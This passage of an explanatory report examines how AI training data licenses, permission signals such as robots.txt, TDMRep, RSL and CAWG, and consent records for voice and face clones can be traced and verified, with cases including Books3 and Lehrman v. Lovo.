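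The sample is also limited because only 7.1% of Hugging Face models (136,890 of 1,922,385) declare their training data, and the rest can't be traced this way. Models whose developers disclose their data may be more carefully licensed than others, or they may just be easier to criticize. The researchers say they don't know which way this biases the results. They also concentrated on popular items. They counted vague tags such as "other" as unknown, which may overstate the number of missing licenses. A dataset with no tag can still have clear terms elsewhere, as in the MS MARCO example.

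More models, 29.6%, declare which earlier model they came from. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) used these links to check 908,449 related models and flagged 55.46% of them for a license conflict or other compliance risk. Most of the flags were for mismatched metadata. Only about 13.2% of the models were flagged under the rule for restrictive terms that should have carried over from an earlier model.

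### Do a dataset's terms bind the model?

Dropping a share-alike label may not be "laundering", because it is legally disputed whether the model needed the label. Share-alike terms apply to adaptations of a work, and it is unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, count as an adaptation of the dataset. If they don't, MiniLM's developers could use Natural Questions and still release the model under Apache-2.0. And if training is fair use, ignoring the dataset's license conditions does not infringe copyright.

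The opposite argument relies on memorization. Models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, and Giorgio Franceschelli and colleagues have compared training to compressing a file. If a court accepted that the weights contain copies of the dataset, distributing the model would probably require permission, and the share-alike terms would matter again. This argument seems stronger for a large text generator that can reproduce whole passages than for MiniLM, which outputs only lists of numbers.

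Contract law could restrict training that copyright law allows. Microsoft states in a notice that anyone who uses MS MARCO automatically agrees to its terms. If that agreement is enforceable, it could bind the people who trained the model. It would be harder to enforce against a company that later downloaded the finished model and never dealt with Microsoft. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley have argued that many restrictions in AI companies' terms of use are legally weak.

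A business that distributes a copy of the model itself more clearly needs to follow the model's license. Courts have enforced the conditions of open-source licenses. In 2024, a Paris appeal court awarded substantial damages against the telecom company Orange for violating one. But an application's license normally covers only the application's own code, so the 314 applications that dropped StarCoder's license type did not free anyone from StarCoder's restrictions, though their users may never hear about those restrictions.

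The July figures are therefore better evidence that warnings were lost than that licenses were broken. The researchers acknowledge that they measured labels as developers encounter them, not the legal position. A checker should still record the source's terms, even though they might not apply, so nobody has to trace the dataset again once a court settles the question.

### Labels without license texts

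Even a permissive license label may come without the documents that should accompany it. Jewitt and colleagues call this "permissive-washing" in their February 2026 audit. They took 28,724 chains in which the dataset, model and application each had a permissive license (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause) and searched each item's files for the full license text and a copyright notice naming the owner.

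| Item | Number checked | Full license text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organizations did no better. Of 462 items from 15 of the most-followed verified organizations on Hugging Face, only seven had both. MiniLM had no full license text either. Models and applications probably differ largely because GitHub users customarily add a license file to a project, while Hugging Face users usually record the license in the model card.

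Even when a dataset or model had both documents, its copyright notice was usually missing from the models or applications that used it. Models kept the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 cases, and applications kept the model's notice in 121 of 2,104. The search looked for the same words, so it would have missed rephrased notices. It also checked only files with likely names, but a fuller scan of 1,089 projects suggested that this restriction could not explain gaps of over 90%.

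It is debatable how much the missing license text matters. According to the audit, reuse may fall outside the license without it, leaving the user with no permission. That argument seems unlikely to help a publisher who chose the Apache-2.0 tag and then sued someone who relied on it, since the tag is good evidence of the publisher's intent and the standard text is easy to find. A missing copyright notice is a more serious problem for tracing, because the user may have no way to find out who granted the license or whether that person owned any rights in the data.

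### Books3 and the wrong licensor

Books3 contained 196,640 books from Bibliotik, a pirate library, and circulated under an MIT label, though the books' copyright holders had granted no such license. Whoever compiled the files could perhaps license their own original work, such as software for converting the books to plain text, but could not license the books themselves.

The methods above would have trouble detecting this. The July study counts an MIT label as a declared, permissive license, so a chain from Books3 to an MIT-licensed application would look sound. The dataset would also have passed the February audit if the compiler had added the standard text and a name. Some of the fully labeled chains in both studies may therefore rest on false labels, and the true share of chains with a licensing problem could be higher than 62.3%.

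A person following the five steps would be more likely to spot the unreliable license label, because the third step is to check what the owner granted. The compiler got the material from a pirate library, which is reason enough to reject the label without contacting any authors. A less notorious source, such as a stranger's upload of 10,000 photographs, would be harder to judge.

The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents copyright owners, forced the withdrawal of Books3 in 2023. By then developers had used it to train models, including Meta's LLaMA and BloombergGPT, and had released or described them under terms that did not indicate where the books came from. Jewitt and colleagues also connect Books3 with the Anthropic settlement, although that settlement did not cover it.

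### Automated tracing and its accuracy

Tracing sources by hand is slow, so researchers at LG built an AI system, AutoCompliance, to do it. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system starts from a dataset's web page, identifies the datasets, websites, software and AI models that went into the dataset, and looks for each one's license terms. It then repeats the search for each source it finds until there are none left to follow.

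The system scores each item from 1 (highest risk) to 5 (lowest) on questions such as whether the license allows modification and whether the data includes personal information. For the overall result, it takes the worst score on each question from anywhere in the chain, and then adds these up with weights:

overall score = Σ (weight of question × lowest score on that question among the dataset and all its sources).

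Suppose two questions each have a weight of 0.5. A dataset scores 5 on both, one of its sources scores 3 and 5, and another scores 5 and 2. The dataset's own score is 5, but its overall score uses the lowest score on each question, so it is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5. This is lower than either source's own score (4 and 3.5) because the two lowest scores come from different sources.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on 216 popular Hugging Face datasets. They measured the overlap between the sources it listed and the correct list by dividing the number of sources on both lists by the number on at least one. For example, if the system found eight of a dataset's ten sources and added a wrong one, the score would be 8/11, or about 73%.

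| | Finding sources | Finding license terms | Time per dataset | Cost per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCompliance | 81.04% | 95.83% | 53 seconds | $0.29 |
| Lawyers with at least 20 hours' training | 64.19% | 87.73% | 40 minutes | $207 |

Two general-purpose AI tools from September 2024 scored below 40% on both tasks, but AI has improved so much since then that current tools might do far better.

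These scores are good for single datasets, but errors add up across a chain. If the system has a 95.83% chance of finding the right terms for any one dataset, and errors are independent, it would get all 21 of MiniLM's declared datasets right about 41% of the time. The lawyers would do so about 6% of the time. Tracing all 21 would cost about $6 with the system and $4,300 with lawyers. It might therefore make sense to run the system on everything and pay a lawyer to examine the sources that matter most.

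Five legal experts compiled the test's correct answers by pooling and discussing what they had found, so no one would be marked wrong for missing a source that all five had missed. Even a correct answer can mislead. For example, an automated checker could accurately report that Books3 had an MIT label.

The researchers then ran the system on 3,612 datasets, including 612 connected with the Data Provenance Initiative's collection. Based on their own license terms, 2,852 appeared suitable for commercial use. Only 605 of those (21%) still did after the system accounted for their sources. UltraFeedback, a dataset for training chatbots, has an MIT license. The system rated it low-risk by itself, but moved it to the highest-risk class because its sources included web pages and text generated by GPT-4.

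This result depends on LG's weights and on the rule that one bad source determines the score, however little of the dataset came from it, so the other 2,247 datasets are not necessarily illegal. The system also rates material copied from the web as high-risk, although some training on it may turn out to be fair use. A company could reasonably adopt a less cautious rule, as long as it kept the list of sources and not just the final grade.

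Missing information was the larger obstacle. Including the sources, the system identified 17,429 separate items but located license terms for only 8,072. A manual review found that most of the rest had no license information online, so a better search tool would not help much. Getting the terms for those 9,357 items would require contacting their owners, if they can be identified.

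## Reading machine-readable permissions for AI training

Few developers can contact the owners of thousands of undocumented sources, so many websites and some media files carry a permission signal, a machine-readable statement that allows, restricts or refuses a use such as AI training. At least four kinds of signal are common. They appear in different places, and a developer who checks only one may miss a refusal in another.

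### robots.txt

A website owner can place a text file called robots.txt on the server to set rules for crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically. Suppose the photographer who took the street-market picture also keeps it on a personal site, with this file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, should stay away from the whole site. Any other crawler follows the rule marked with an asterisk and may copy everything. Quinn (2025), of the news-technology body IPTC, notes that owners have to refuse each bot individually. A new crawler can therefore enter by default unless the photographer also blocks crawlers in general. If an Allow and a Disallow rule both match an address, the rule with the longer path normally applies.

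Only the person or company running the server can edit robots.txt. On a photo-sharing site, that is the site's owner, not the photographer. The rules cover visits to addresses on that site, so they don't affect copies of the picture elsewhere. AI crawlers also differ considerably in how they treat the file, according to a workshop report from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

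### The TDM Reservation Protocol and Really Simple Licensing

The W3C Community Group's *TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep)* (2024) was a response to the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining (TDM), which lets rightsholders reserve their works against commercial mining. It is not an official W3C web standard. The photographer could reserve every JPEG in one folder by adding a file named tdmrep.json to the server:

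```
[
  { "location": "/photos/*.jpg", "tdm-reservation": 1 }
]
```

A value of 1 means that the rightsholder reserves mining rights, and 0 means that they do not. An optional second entry gives the address of a policy with contact details and license offers. The server can also send the value in a header, a short block of information that accompanies each file it delivers. Publishers can put the value inside a web page, an EPUB book or a PDF. The protocol has no equivalent for a JPEG, so a copied photograph does not carry the reservation.

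If these statements conflict, the header overrides the site-wide file, and a value inside a page, book or PDF overrides both. So a permissive header can cancel a site-wide refusal.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a publisher set terms and prices as well as refuse. The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) had editors from companies including Yahoo and Condé Nast. The main part of a refusal looks like this:

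```
<content url="/photos/">
  <license>
    <prohibits type="usage">ai-train</prohibits>
  </license>
</content>
```

A developer can find the full RSL document through a "License" line in robots.txt, a header or a link in the page. The publisher can charge a fee for training, or permit it only for non-commercial users or in certain countries. Terms for a narrower set of addresses override site-wide terms, and if the same terms both permit and prohibit a use, the prohibition applies. Developers must check for changes every 30 days unless the publisher sets another period. RSL terms usually apply to web addresses, but a publisher can also embed them in a media file.

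### The CAWG training assertion

The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) puts its signal in a content credential, a signed record attached to a media file. In the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024), a draft update, the relevant entries take this form:

```
"cawg.ai_generative_training": { "use": "notAllowed" },
"cawg.ai_training": { "use": "allowed" }
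```

With these two lines, the photographer forbids training an image generator on the picture but allows training other models, such as one that labels objects. Two more entries cover data mining and giving the picture to a trained model as input. Developers must treat the third possible value, "constrained", as a refusal unless they have further information. The draft has no rule for conflicts between the credential and a website's signals.

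The person who signs the credential may be the author, the rightsholder or somebody else. The signal travels with the file until someone removes the metadata, the descriptive information stored with the picture. Bitkom (2026), a German digital industry association, reports that people often remove it, including publishers themselves. Photographers can also use a simpler IPTC metadata field, which needs no signed credential but can be lost in the same way. Quinn described neither signal as widely implemented in 2025.

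| Signal | Attaches to | Who sets it | If the JPEG moves to another site | If statements conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Addresses on one site | Whoever runs the server | Lost | Longest matching path wins |
| TDMRep | Addresses, or some types of file | Rightsholder or publisher with access to the server | Lost | Header overrides site file; value inside a page, EPUB or PDF overrides both |
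| RSL | Addresses, or a media file | Publisher | Lost unless embedded | Narrower terms win, then prohibitions |
| CAWG assertion | One file | Signer of the credential | Kept unless someone strips it | No rule for conflicts with site signals |

### The IETF's unfinished vocabulary

These signals also differ in what they mean by "training". The IETF set up a working group in January 2025 to agree on common terms. The September draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) proposes short statements such as `train-ai=n, search=y`, which refuses AI training, allows use in a search engine, and leaves every other use "unknown". Developers can decide for themselves how to treat an unknown preference.

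The draft's "AI training" category covers only generative models. A company that trained a face-recognition system on the street-market photograph would not violate `train-ai=n`, although facial recognition was the use that surprised the Flickr photographers whose photos were in IBM's dataset. RSL's `ai-train` covers training any AI model. The draft's format is also case-sensitive, so if the photographer typed `Train-AI=n`, software would record the preference as unknown.

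Agreement has been slow. *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (IETF, 2025) says that the IETF asked for final comments that September and got a response it had not anticipated. The chairs later acknowledged in IETF slides that this last call had failed, and they moved the target from August 2025 to August 2026. By March 2026 the group had removed many contentious terms, according to IETF minutes (2026), but the September draft still carries a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus.

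A companion draft explains how to attach the preferences to web content. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page listed it as expired in mid-2026. In early November, the group's mailing list carried an agenda for a meeting in San Francisco and a poll about another in February 2027. Developers can read the draft signals where they find them, but the signals are not a settled standard.

### When the photograph is reposted

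Suppose the photographer has refused generative training through robots.txt, TDMRep, RSL and a CAWG assertion. A travel blogger then copies the picture to a blog whose robots.txt allows all crawlers, whose `tdm-reservation` is set to 0 and whose RSL terms permit training. A crawler visiting the blog finds these three permissions. The photographer's robots.txt, TDMRep and RSL refusals are still on the original server, which the crawler has no reason to check.

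The outcome depends on whether the CAWG assertion is still in the copy. If the blog's software removed the metadata when it resized the picture, nothing in the copy contradicts the blogger. If the credential survived, the file contains a refusal but the site gives permission. Under Keller and Thomson's default rule, the most restrictive statement applies, so the developer would leave the picture out. A crawler that follows only TDMRep would take the picture, because TDMRep does not cover metadata in a JPEG.

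The restrictive rule seems better for this case because leaving out one photograph makes almost no difference to a developer, whereas removing its influence from a trained model is difficult. But under this rule, anyone who can attach a refusal can block a use that the real owner wants, and the harm is greater if one platform refuses on behalf of millions of users who had no say.

The blogger had no right to license the picture for training, so the blog's permission adds nothing to the license chain. But the photographer's original open license is irrevocable, and a developer who meets its conditions may still have permission despite the later refusals. Keller and Thomson likewise expect a legal agreement that explicitly permits a use to override a general preference. A developer should therefore record the license and the signals separately, with the dates of each.

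None of these four signals shows whether the woman in the picture agreed. She controls neither website and did not sign the credential. Her wishes might be recorded in a likeness registry, for example under the Human Consent Standard, but a crawler that reads only these signals would not find them there.

### Opt-outs and a possible registry in Europe

A refusal can have direct legal effect under the EU's text and data mining exception, but courts have not settled what makes one valid. According to the law firm Garrigues, Hamburg's Higher Regional Court held in a case about the LAION image dataset that automated systems must be able to find, interpret and apply the refusal. A sentence in a website's terms of service might fail that test. Germany's Supreme Court is reviewing the judgment, and the EU's Court of Justice has a related case before it.

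The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting rights reservations. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) explains that signatories to a voluntary code have promised to obey robots.txt and other suitable protocols identified through an EU process. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* gives the criteria for these protocols, which include wide adoption by rightsholders. TDMRep and the CAWG assertion may struggle to meet the adoption criterion. Project DISCO, a technology-industry advocacy site, reports that participants disagreed at the first workshop on the list of protocols, held in June 2026.

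A registry could deal with part of the reposting problem, but so far the EU has only studied one. Preiss (2026) reports in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* that the Commission's study found a registry feasible and proposed a pilot to test a central search tool linked to industry or national bodies that handle registrations.

The registry would use digital fingerprints, short codes that software calculates from the content itself. Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* explains that a fingerprint stays stable when someone renames a file, converts it or makes a nearly identical copy. A developer could calculate the fingerprint of the blog's copy and use it to find the photographer's refusal, even with the metadata gone.

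The proposed registry would not decide who owns a work, however, so a stranger might be able to register the photograph unless the participating bodies checked ownership. Bitkom criticizes an existing service, Spawning's Do Not Train registry, for leaving room for fraud because it verifies neither identity nor ownership. A false refusal would do less damage than a false license, but it could still cost the photographer a sale.

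STM, an association of academic publishers, also expects the registry to be expensive and doubts that it would resolve concerns about whether AI companies comply (*EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*). The Greek copyright organization OPI notes that the registry would supplement existing opt-outs, so developers would have one more place to check.

### How often image owners leave a notice

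*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) looks for restrictions in DataComp CommonPool, an index of 12.8 billion web images and their captions. CommonPool contains the addresses of the images, not the images themselves, so each developer who uses it has to download the images again. The study uses two English-language samples, in which about 4.8 million and 47.7 million images were still available.

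They searched for copyright notices such as "©" in the captions and in any text visible in the pictures. They also checked the copyright field in EXIF data, which cameras and editing software store inside image files. The smaller sample gave these results:

| Where they looked | Images found | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | 10,585 | 0.22% |
| Text in the picture | 4,307 | 0.09% |
| EXIF copyright field | 108,951 | 2.27% |
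| Any of the three | 123,096 | 2.56% |

The separate counts add up to only 747 more than the combined total, so at most 747 images (0.6% of those found) turned up in more than one search. The overlap is small partly because the notices are rare. If the three types were unrelated, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 350. Still, the small overlap means that one search cannot replace the others. A developer who read only captions would miss 91% of the images found, while one who read only EXIF data would miss about 11%.

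The larger sample had nearly the same proportions, and from these Lee and colleagues estimated that about 122 million English-captioned images in the full collection carry some copyright notice or claim. Such a mark is not necessarily a refusal, because a photographer can put "©" on a picture and still license it openly, as the street-market photographer might have done.

Watermarks, such as a photographer's name printed across a picture, were more common and harder for software to find. The researchers examined 955 random images by eye and found watermarks on 106, or 11.1% (95% confidence interval 9% to 13%). One detection program found 96% of the watermarks in a standard test set but only 52% of those in the CommonPool images, where most of its detections were false. The programs tended to mistake ordinary text for a watermark. In a separate sample, LAION's published watermark scores flagged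 about half of the watermarked images, and only a third of the flagged images had a watermark.

Lee and colleagues read the terms of service of the 50 domains that supplied the most images. These domains supplied 2.1 million of the 4.8 million images in the sample, or about 44%. About 60% of those 2.1 million images were on sites that prohibited scraping (automated bulk copying), though few of the bans mentioned AI. Images from sites with a known ban therefore make up about 26% of the sample, but Lee and colleagues did not examine the terms of the other domains.

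Even the 60% is uncertain, because nearly half of the images from the top domains came from website hosts or delivery networks, which store pictures for other companies. The terms of Amazon's storage service reveal little about the website that displayed a picture, and CommonPool does not record that page's address. If the street-market photograph were in the index, a developer could have the image's address and caption but no way to find the page where the photographer had posted the terms.

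Whether robots.txt blocks a crawler often depends on the crawler's name. Among images whose host had a rule for GPTBot, 93.1% were on hosts that blocked it completely. Among those whose host had a rule for all crawlers, only 3.9% were on hosts that blocked them all. A developer downloading CommonPool does not normally use GPTBot's name, so the photographer's file above would block OpenAI but not that developer.

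A site's permissions can also change after it is crawled. CommonPool's creators took its image addresses from Common Crawl, a web archive that obeys robots.txt, yet many of the sites hosting those images now block Common Crawl's bot. Lee and colleagues suspect that the owners added the block after the archive had visited. Because CommonPool still links to those images, a developer should check the current signals before downloading them and not rely on the archive's earlier compliance.

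### Signals, licenses and proof of compliance

A developer who finds no refusal has not necessarily received a license. In the EU, the developer may be able to rely on the mining exception. The W3C Community Group warns that elsewhere, the absence of a reservation does not imply permission. A TDMRep value of 0 is more explicit, but by itself it does not identify the owner or show that the person who set it had any authority.

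With RSL, a publisher can name a license server, and a developer must then obtain a license from it before using the material, even if the license is free. This gives the developer a record of a transaction with a particular publisher. The license still needs the same checks as any other, because a newspaper might offer its whole site for training, including agency photographs that it only bought the right to print once.

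To prove compliance, a developer who claims to respect refusals should be able to produce dated copies of the permission signals, a log of downloads and a list of the items left out. A saved robots.txt file shows that the developer knew the rule, but not that the crawler followed it. Website owners can compare the developer's log with their own records of visits, though this comparison will not reveal a crawler that used a false name or a copy obtained elsewhere.

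### What developers disclose or certify

The AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data. In the European Commission's July 2025 template, companies describe their public and private datasets and list all large public ones. For scraped material, they must name their crawlers, give the collection period, describe the content and list the top 10% of domains. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

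A company that scraped a million domains would therefore list 100,000, and the photographer's personal site would probably be among the 900,000 it left out. The list of datasets may be more useful. If it included CommonPool, the photographer could search the public index for the picture's address. A match would mean that the developer might have downloaded the picture, but it wouldn't prove that it did, because about a quarter of the images in the English-language samples were no longer available to the researchers.

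The EU's AI Office, which gained enforcement powers in August 2026, assesses whether the summaries follow the template. This is a much weaker check than verifying a license for each item. The Commission also recommends, but does not require, that companies answer rightsholders' questions about particular domains.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published provenance standards for datasets that change hands between businesses. The standards are essentially a common set of labels that the supplier fills in to describe a dataset's source, history and permitted use, including its license and the location of any consent documents. A completed label makes a missing consent document easier to notice, but using the standards does not mean that the Alliance has read any consent documents or contacted the people who signed them.

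Fairly Trained, a nonprofit founded by the former Stability AI executive Ed Newton-Rex, certifies generative models whose developers do not rely on fair use or similar exceptions. Training material must be licensed for the purpose, openly licensed on suitable terms, in the public domain or owned by the developer. The nonprofit reviews a written submission about where the data came from and how the developer checks rights and keeps records. This is a stronger check than a label the supplier completes alone, because someone outside the company can ask questions and refuse the certificate.

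But a developer can leave a file out of a written submission, or honestly describe a license from a supplier who had no rights to grant. The certificate also mainly concerns copyright. If a certified image model had trained on the street-market photograph, a buyer would have some reason to believe the photographer's license allowed it, but would still have to ask whether the woman had consented.

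## Recording consent when a face or voice is cloned

Unlike a photograph, which records something a person did, a clone of their face or voice could show them saying things they never said, for as long as somebody keeps the model. Anyone who agrees to be cloned is therefore agreeing to performances that nobody has written yet, and a signature alone doesn't show much about what kinds they had in mind.

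### How research recordings became a voice for sale

The messages in *Lehrman v. Lovo* are unusually good evidence of what an actor agreed to, because Paul Lehrman asked about the intended use before he delivered anything. In May 2020 he asked the anonymous buyer on Fiverr to guarantee that the scripts would be used only for the stated research project. The buyer agreed and confirmed that nobody would repurpose the script and use it in a different order. According to the actors' complaint, Lovo made the clone of his voice, named Kyle Snow, the default voice in its software and used it in tutorials and advertisements.

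When the actors' lawyers complained in August 2023, Lovo replied that its use was "fully permissioned". In court it relied on a general clause in Fiverr's terms that gives buyers all intellectual property rights in delivered work. A reviewer who read only that clause would have agreed with Lovo, but Judge Oetken thought the next paragraph, which gives voice-over buyers much narrower rights, could plausibly override it.

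Three of his other rulings bear on consent records:

- New York requires a written record of agreements that can't be completed within a year. Chat messages could meet that requirement, although a screen name such as "User25199087" tells an outside checker nothing about who made the agreement.
- Claims under New York's likeness statute normally expire a year after first publication, and Lovo had published the voices earlier than that. Because a clone keeps producing new recordings, the actors could plausibly argue that later ones restarted the clock.
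- Lovo's promise of full commercial rights was not false advertising under federal trademark law, even if untrue, because it concerned the voices' licensing status and not their qualities. Claims under state consumer protection law survived.

No court has decided whether the allegations are true. The actors filed a new complaint in July 2025, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, and Lovo again asked Oetken to dismiss the case. Oetken paused the case on 28 May 2026 because Lovo had filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) puts Lovo's estimated assets at $245,224. If a bankrupt company's assets include voice models, a stranger might buy them, so a consent record should also cover what happens to the clone if the company closes or sells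 it.

### What the record should contain

For the furniture advertisement, a usable record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The actor's legal and professional names, and contact details that did not come from the seller | Whose voice is behind the product name? |
| Recordings | Four files from a session on 12 January, and no others | Could the service add the actor's old podcasts? |
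| Permitted uses | Radio advertisements for this shop, from scripts the actor has approved; no training of other voices | Could the agency use the clone for another client? |
| Territory | Ohio and Indiana, including the stations' online streams | Does a listener in Texas matter? |
| Duration | 1 March to 31 May | Can the shop repeat the advertisement in June? |
| Payment | $2,000, due before the first broadcast | Does permission begin if nobody pays? |
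| Revocation | On 14 days' notice; the service then deletes the clone, and the agency withdraws the advertisement | What has to stop, and when? |
| Signer's authority | The actor signed personally; no other company holds exclusive rights to the voice | Could somebody else object? |

The "permitted uses" entry needs the most care. Making a clone, using it in one advertisement, renting it to subscribers and training a general voice generator are separate uses, and the record should list each as allowed or refused. The payment entry can help a checker judge whether the rest of the record is believable. For example, $400 would be surprisingly low for the right to sell an actor's voice indefinitely, although some actors might accept it.

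Revocation, the withdrawal of a permission that was valid when given, is difficult to carry out. The service can stop generating speech within minutes, and the agency can probably pull an advertisement within days, but nobody can easily remove the actor's influence from a general model already trained on the recordings. The parties should decide in advance whether a withdrawal applies to new speech, existing advertisements, the trained model, or some combination of these. They also need a way to notify the agency of a withdrawal, because a copy of the record that it downloaded in March would still look genuine in May, even if the actor had withdrawn in April.

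### California's rule on vague clauses

California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, deals with contracts that let an employer replace a performer with a digital replica. Under the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, which contains the rule, such a clause is unenforceable only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. It allows a replica of the person's voice or likeness to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
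2. It does not include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses.
3. The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms set out clearly in a signed or initialed document, nor a union whose collective agreement expressly covers replicas.

Suppose an actor signs a contract to record six advertisements, and one clause lets the producer use a replica of the actor's voice "for any purpose". If the actor had no lawyer or union, the producer can't enforce that clause to make a seventh advertisement with a clone. If a lawyer negotiated the replica rights and the actor signed clear commercial terms, the clause may be enforceable. So a checker can't judge a vague clause without knowing who represented the actor.

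As an exception to the second condition, a clause without a specific description can still be enforced if the uses are consistent with the contract and with the fundamental character of the original recording. Correcting a misread price in one of the six advertisements would probably qualify, but a political message would not.

The rule applies to new performances fixed (recorded) on or after 1 January 2025, whatever the date of the contract, so it can affect old agreements with broad wording. For example, an actor might have signed a contract in 2012 covering "all media now known or later invented", without a lawyer or union. The producer might argue that this wording includes cloning, but the clause would probably still be too vague to support a replacement performance recorded in 2026. If the wording doesn't include cloning, the producer never had permission. An actor who had a qualifying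 lawyer or union agreement in 2012 would be in a weaker position. A cautious producer would get a new consent in either case.

AB 2602 doesn't require a territory, an end date or a right to withdraw, all of which a complete consent record would include. It also doesn't affect exclusivity terms, so an actor who gets out of a replica clause may still be barred from working for a competitor. The law would have done little for Lehrman, whose messages did not mention replicas.

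New York has a very similar rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *Digital Avatars Deep Dive Series*. WashU Law's *Regulating AI and Digital Replicas in Publicity Rights* lists nine state measures that took effect between April 2024 and January 2026, so a standard release form from 2023 predates all of them. A version of the federal NO FAKES bill, introduced in May 2026, is also before Congress.

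### Union contracts

SAG-AFTRA, the main American actors' union, has stricter terms for the productions its contracts cover. Under its 2023 film and television contracts, a performer agrees to a replica in a separate document or in a clause that they sign or initial separately. The producer has to give a reasonably specific description of the intended use, even if the performer has a lawyer. A producer who scans an actor during a job and uses the replica in the same production pays the actor for the days the work would have taken in person. The two sides negotiate the price of a replica built from existing footage.

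SAG-AFTRA members ratified a four-year replacement contract in June 2026, with 91.42% of votes in favor. *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), in the union's magazine, lists new AI protections among the contract's gains. Members also approved new television animation agreements that October (Ray, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*, 2026). Lang's *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (2026) reports that these agreements also expand the AI protections. A consent form that cites "the SAG-AFTRA agreement" is therefore incomplete without the contract's name and year.

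Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their 'digital replicas'* (2026) reports that, under a British deal announced in November 2026, producers will obtain permission to use an actor's replica only for a specific project, and no longer "blanket consent". A project-specific permission is easier to verify than a long list of uses, because a reviewer only has to check whether the clone appears in the named production. But it would work poorly for a voice-cloning service, because its customers choose their projects after the actor has signed.

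Union terms also don't cover many of the people most likely to be cloned cheaply. A freelancer who sells a recording through an online marketplace, for example, may work outside any collective agreement.

### When someone else signs

An agent's signature is useful only with proof of what the actor authorized the agent to do. A 2015 agreement that lets an agent book recording sessions doesn't obviously let the agent license a permanent copy of the actor's voice. The representation test in AB 2602 includes lawyers and unions but not talent agents, so a vague replica clause doesn't become enforceable just because an agent negotiated a good fee. The checker should keep a copy of the agent's authority and, if possible, confirm the deal with the actor.

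For a dead performer, an heir or the estate has to consent. Morrison Foerster explains that another California law, AB 1836, makes people liable for producing or distributing an unauthorized replica of a deceased personality in a film or sound recording. The record should include the will, court order or contract that gives the signer control, and note whether other heirs share that control. The performer can't read a statement or join a video call, so the check depends entirely on documents, and forgers of art provenance did best when checks relied on documents.

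A parent or guardian must sign for a child and provide evidence of the relationship. A sensible record would also include the child's date of birth and an end date for the consent no later than adulthood, when the person can decide for themselves. Some services, including the large voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, prohibit cloning minors' voices, but enforcing a ban still requires a way to recognize minors. In an April 2026 letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Margaret Hassan asked ElevenLabs how it enforces its ban and how it prevents misuse of the child-like synthetic voices in its library.

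### How cloning services check consent

In the simplest check, the user uploads a recording and ticks a box to declare a right to clone the voice. The service can rely on this statement if somebody complains, but an impostor can tick the box just as easily as the voice's owner. The statement is also weak evidence against someone who lied if the account holder supplied only an email address.

A spoken statement involves the person whose voice it is. A careful version works like this:

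1. The service displays a sentence, preferably one it has just generated for this request.
2. The speaker reads it aloud into a microphone.
3. Software transcribes the recording and compares the words with the sentence.
4. Other software converts the statement and the uploaded sample into lists of numbers that describe each voice, and measures how similar they are.
5. The service looks for signs of playback or synthetic speech, then accepts the request if the similarity is above a chosen threshold.

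If the service skips the third step, it can't tell whether the speaker agreed to anything. If it skips the fourth, it may have a valid statement from the wrong person. The fifth is probably the hardest, because the technology the service sells can also be used to fake a convincing statement.

In a live video check, the person follows unpredictable instructions on camera while software compares their face with the footage supplied for the clone. This suits avatars (synthetic video presenters). It is less direct for voice clones, because the service must also establish that the person on camera is the speaker in the audio sample.

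For an identity-document check, the person photographs a passport or driving license. The service examines it for signs of forgery and compares the portrait with a live image of the person. This can attach a legal name to the account, but only if the service has also connected the face to the voice. The service then has to protect the sensitive documents it holds.

| Check | What a pass supports | What remains open |
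|---|---|---|
| Tick box | The account holder claimed a right to the voice | Whether the claim is true, and who made it |
| Matched spoken statement | Someone with a matching voice read the words | The speaker's name, and whether the speech was live |
| Live video | A person matching the footage took part | The person's legal name and authority |
| Identity document | A named person resembles the document's portrait | Whether the voice sample belongs to that person |

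These checks cover the permitted uses only if the service includes those uses in the statement. The actor could read "I agree to radio advertisements for this furniture shop until 31 May" instead of "I consent to the cloning of my voice". This would take a few more seconds and tie the identity check to the terms. But it would not have protected Lehrman, because cloning services run these checks on their customers, and Lovo was itself the buyer that allegedly went beyond its permission.

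### Consumer Reports' test and what has changed

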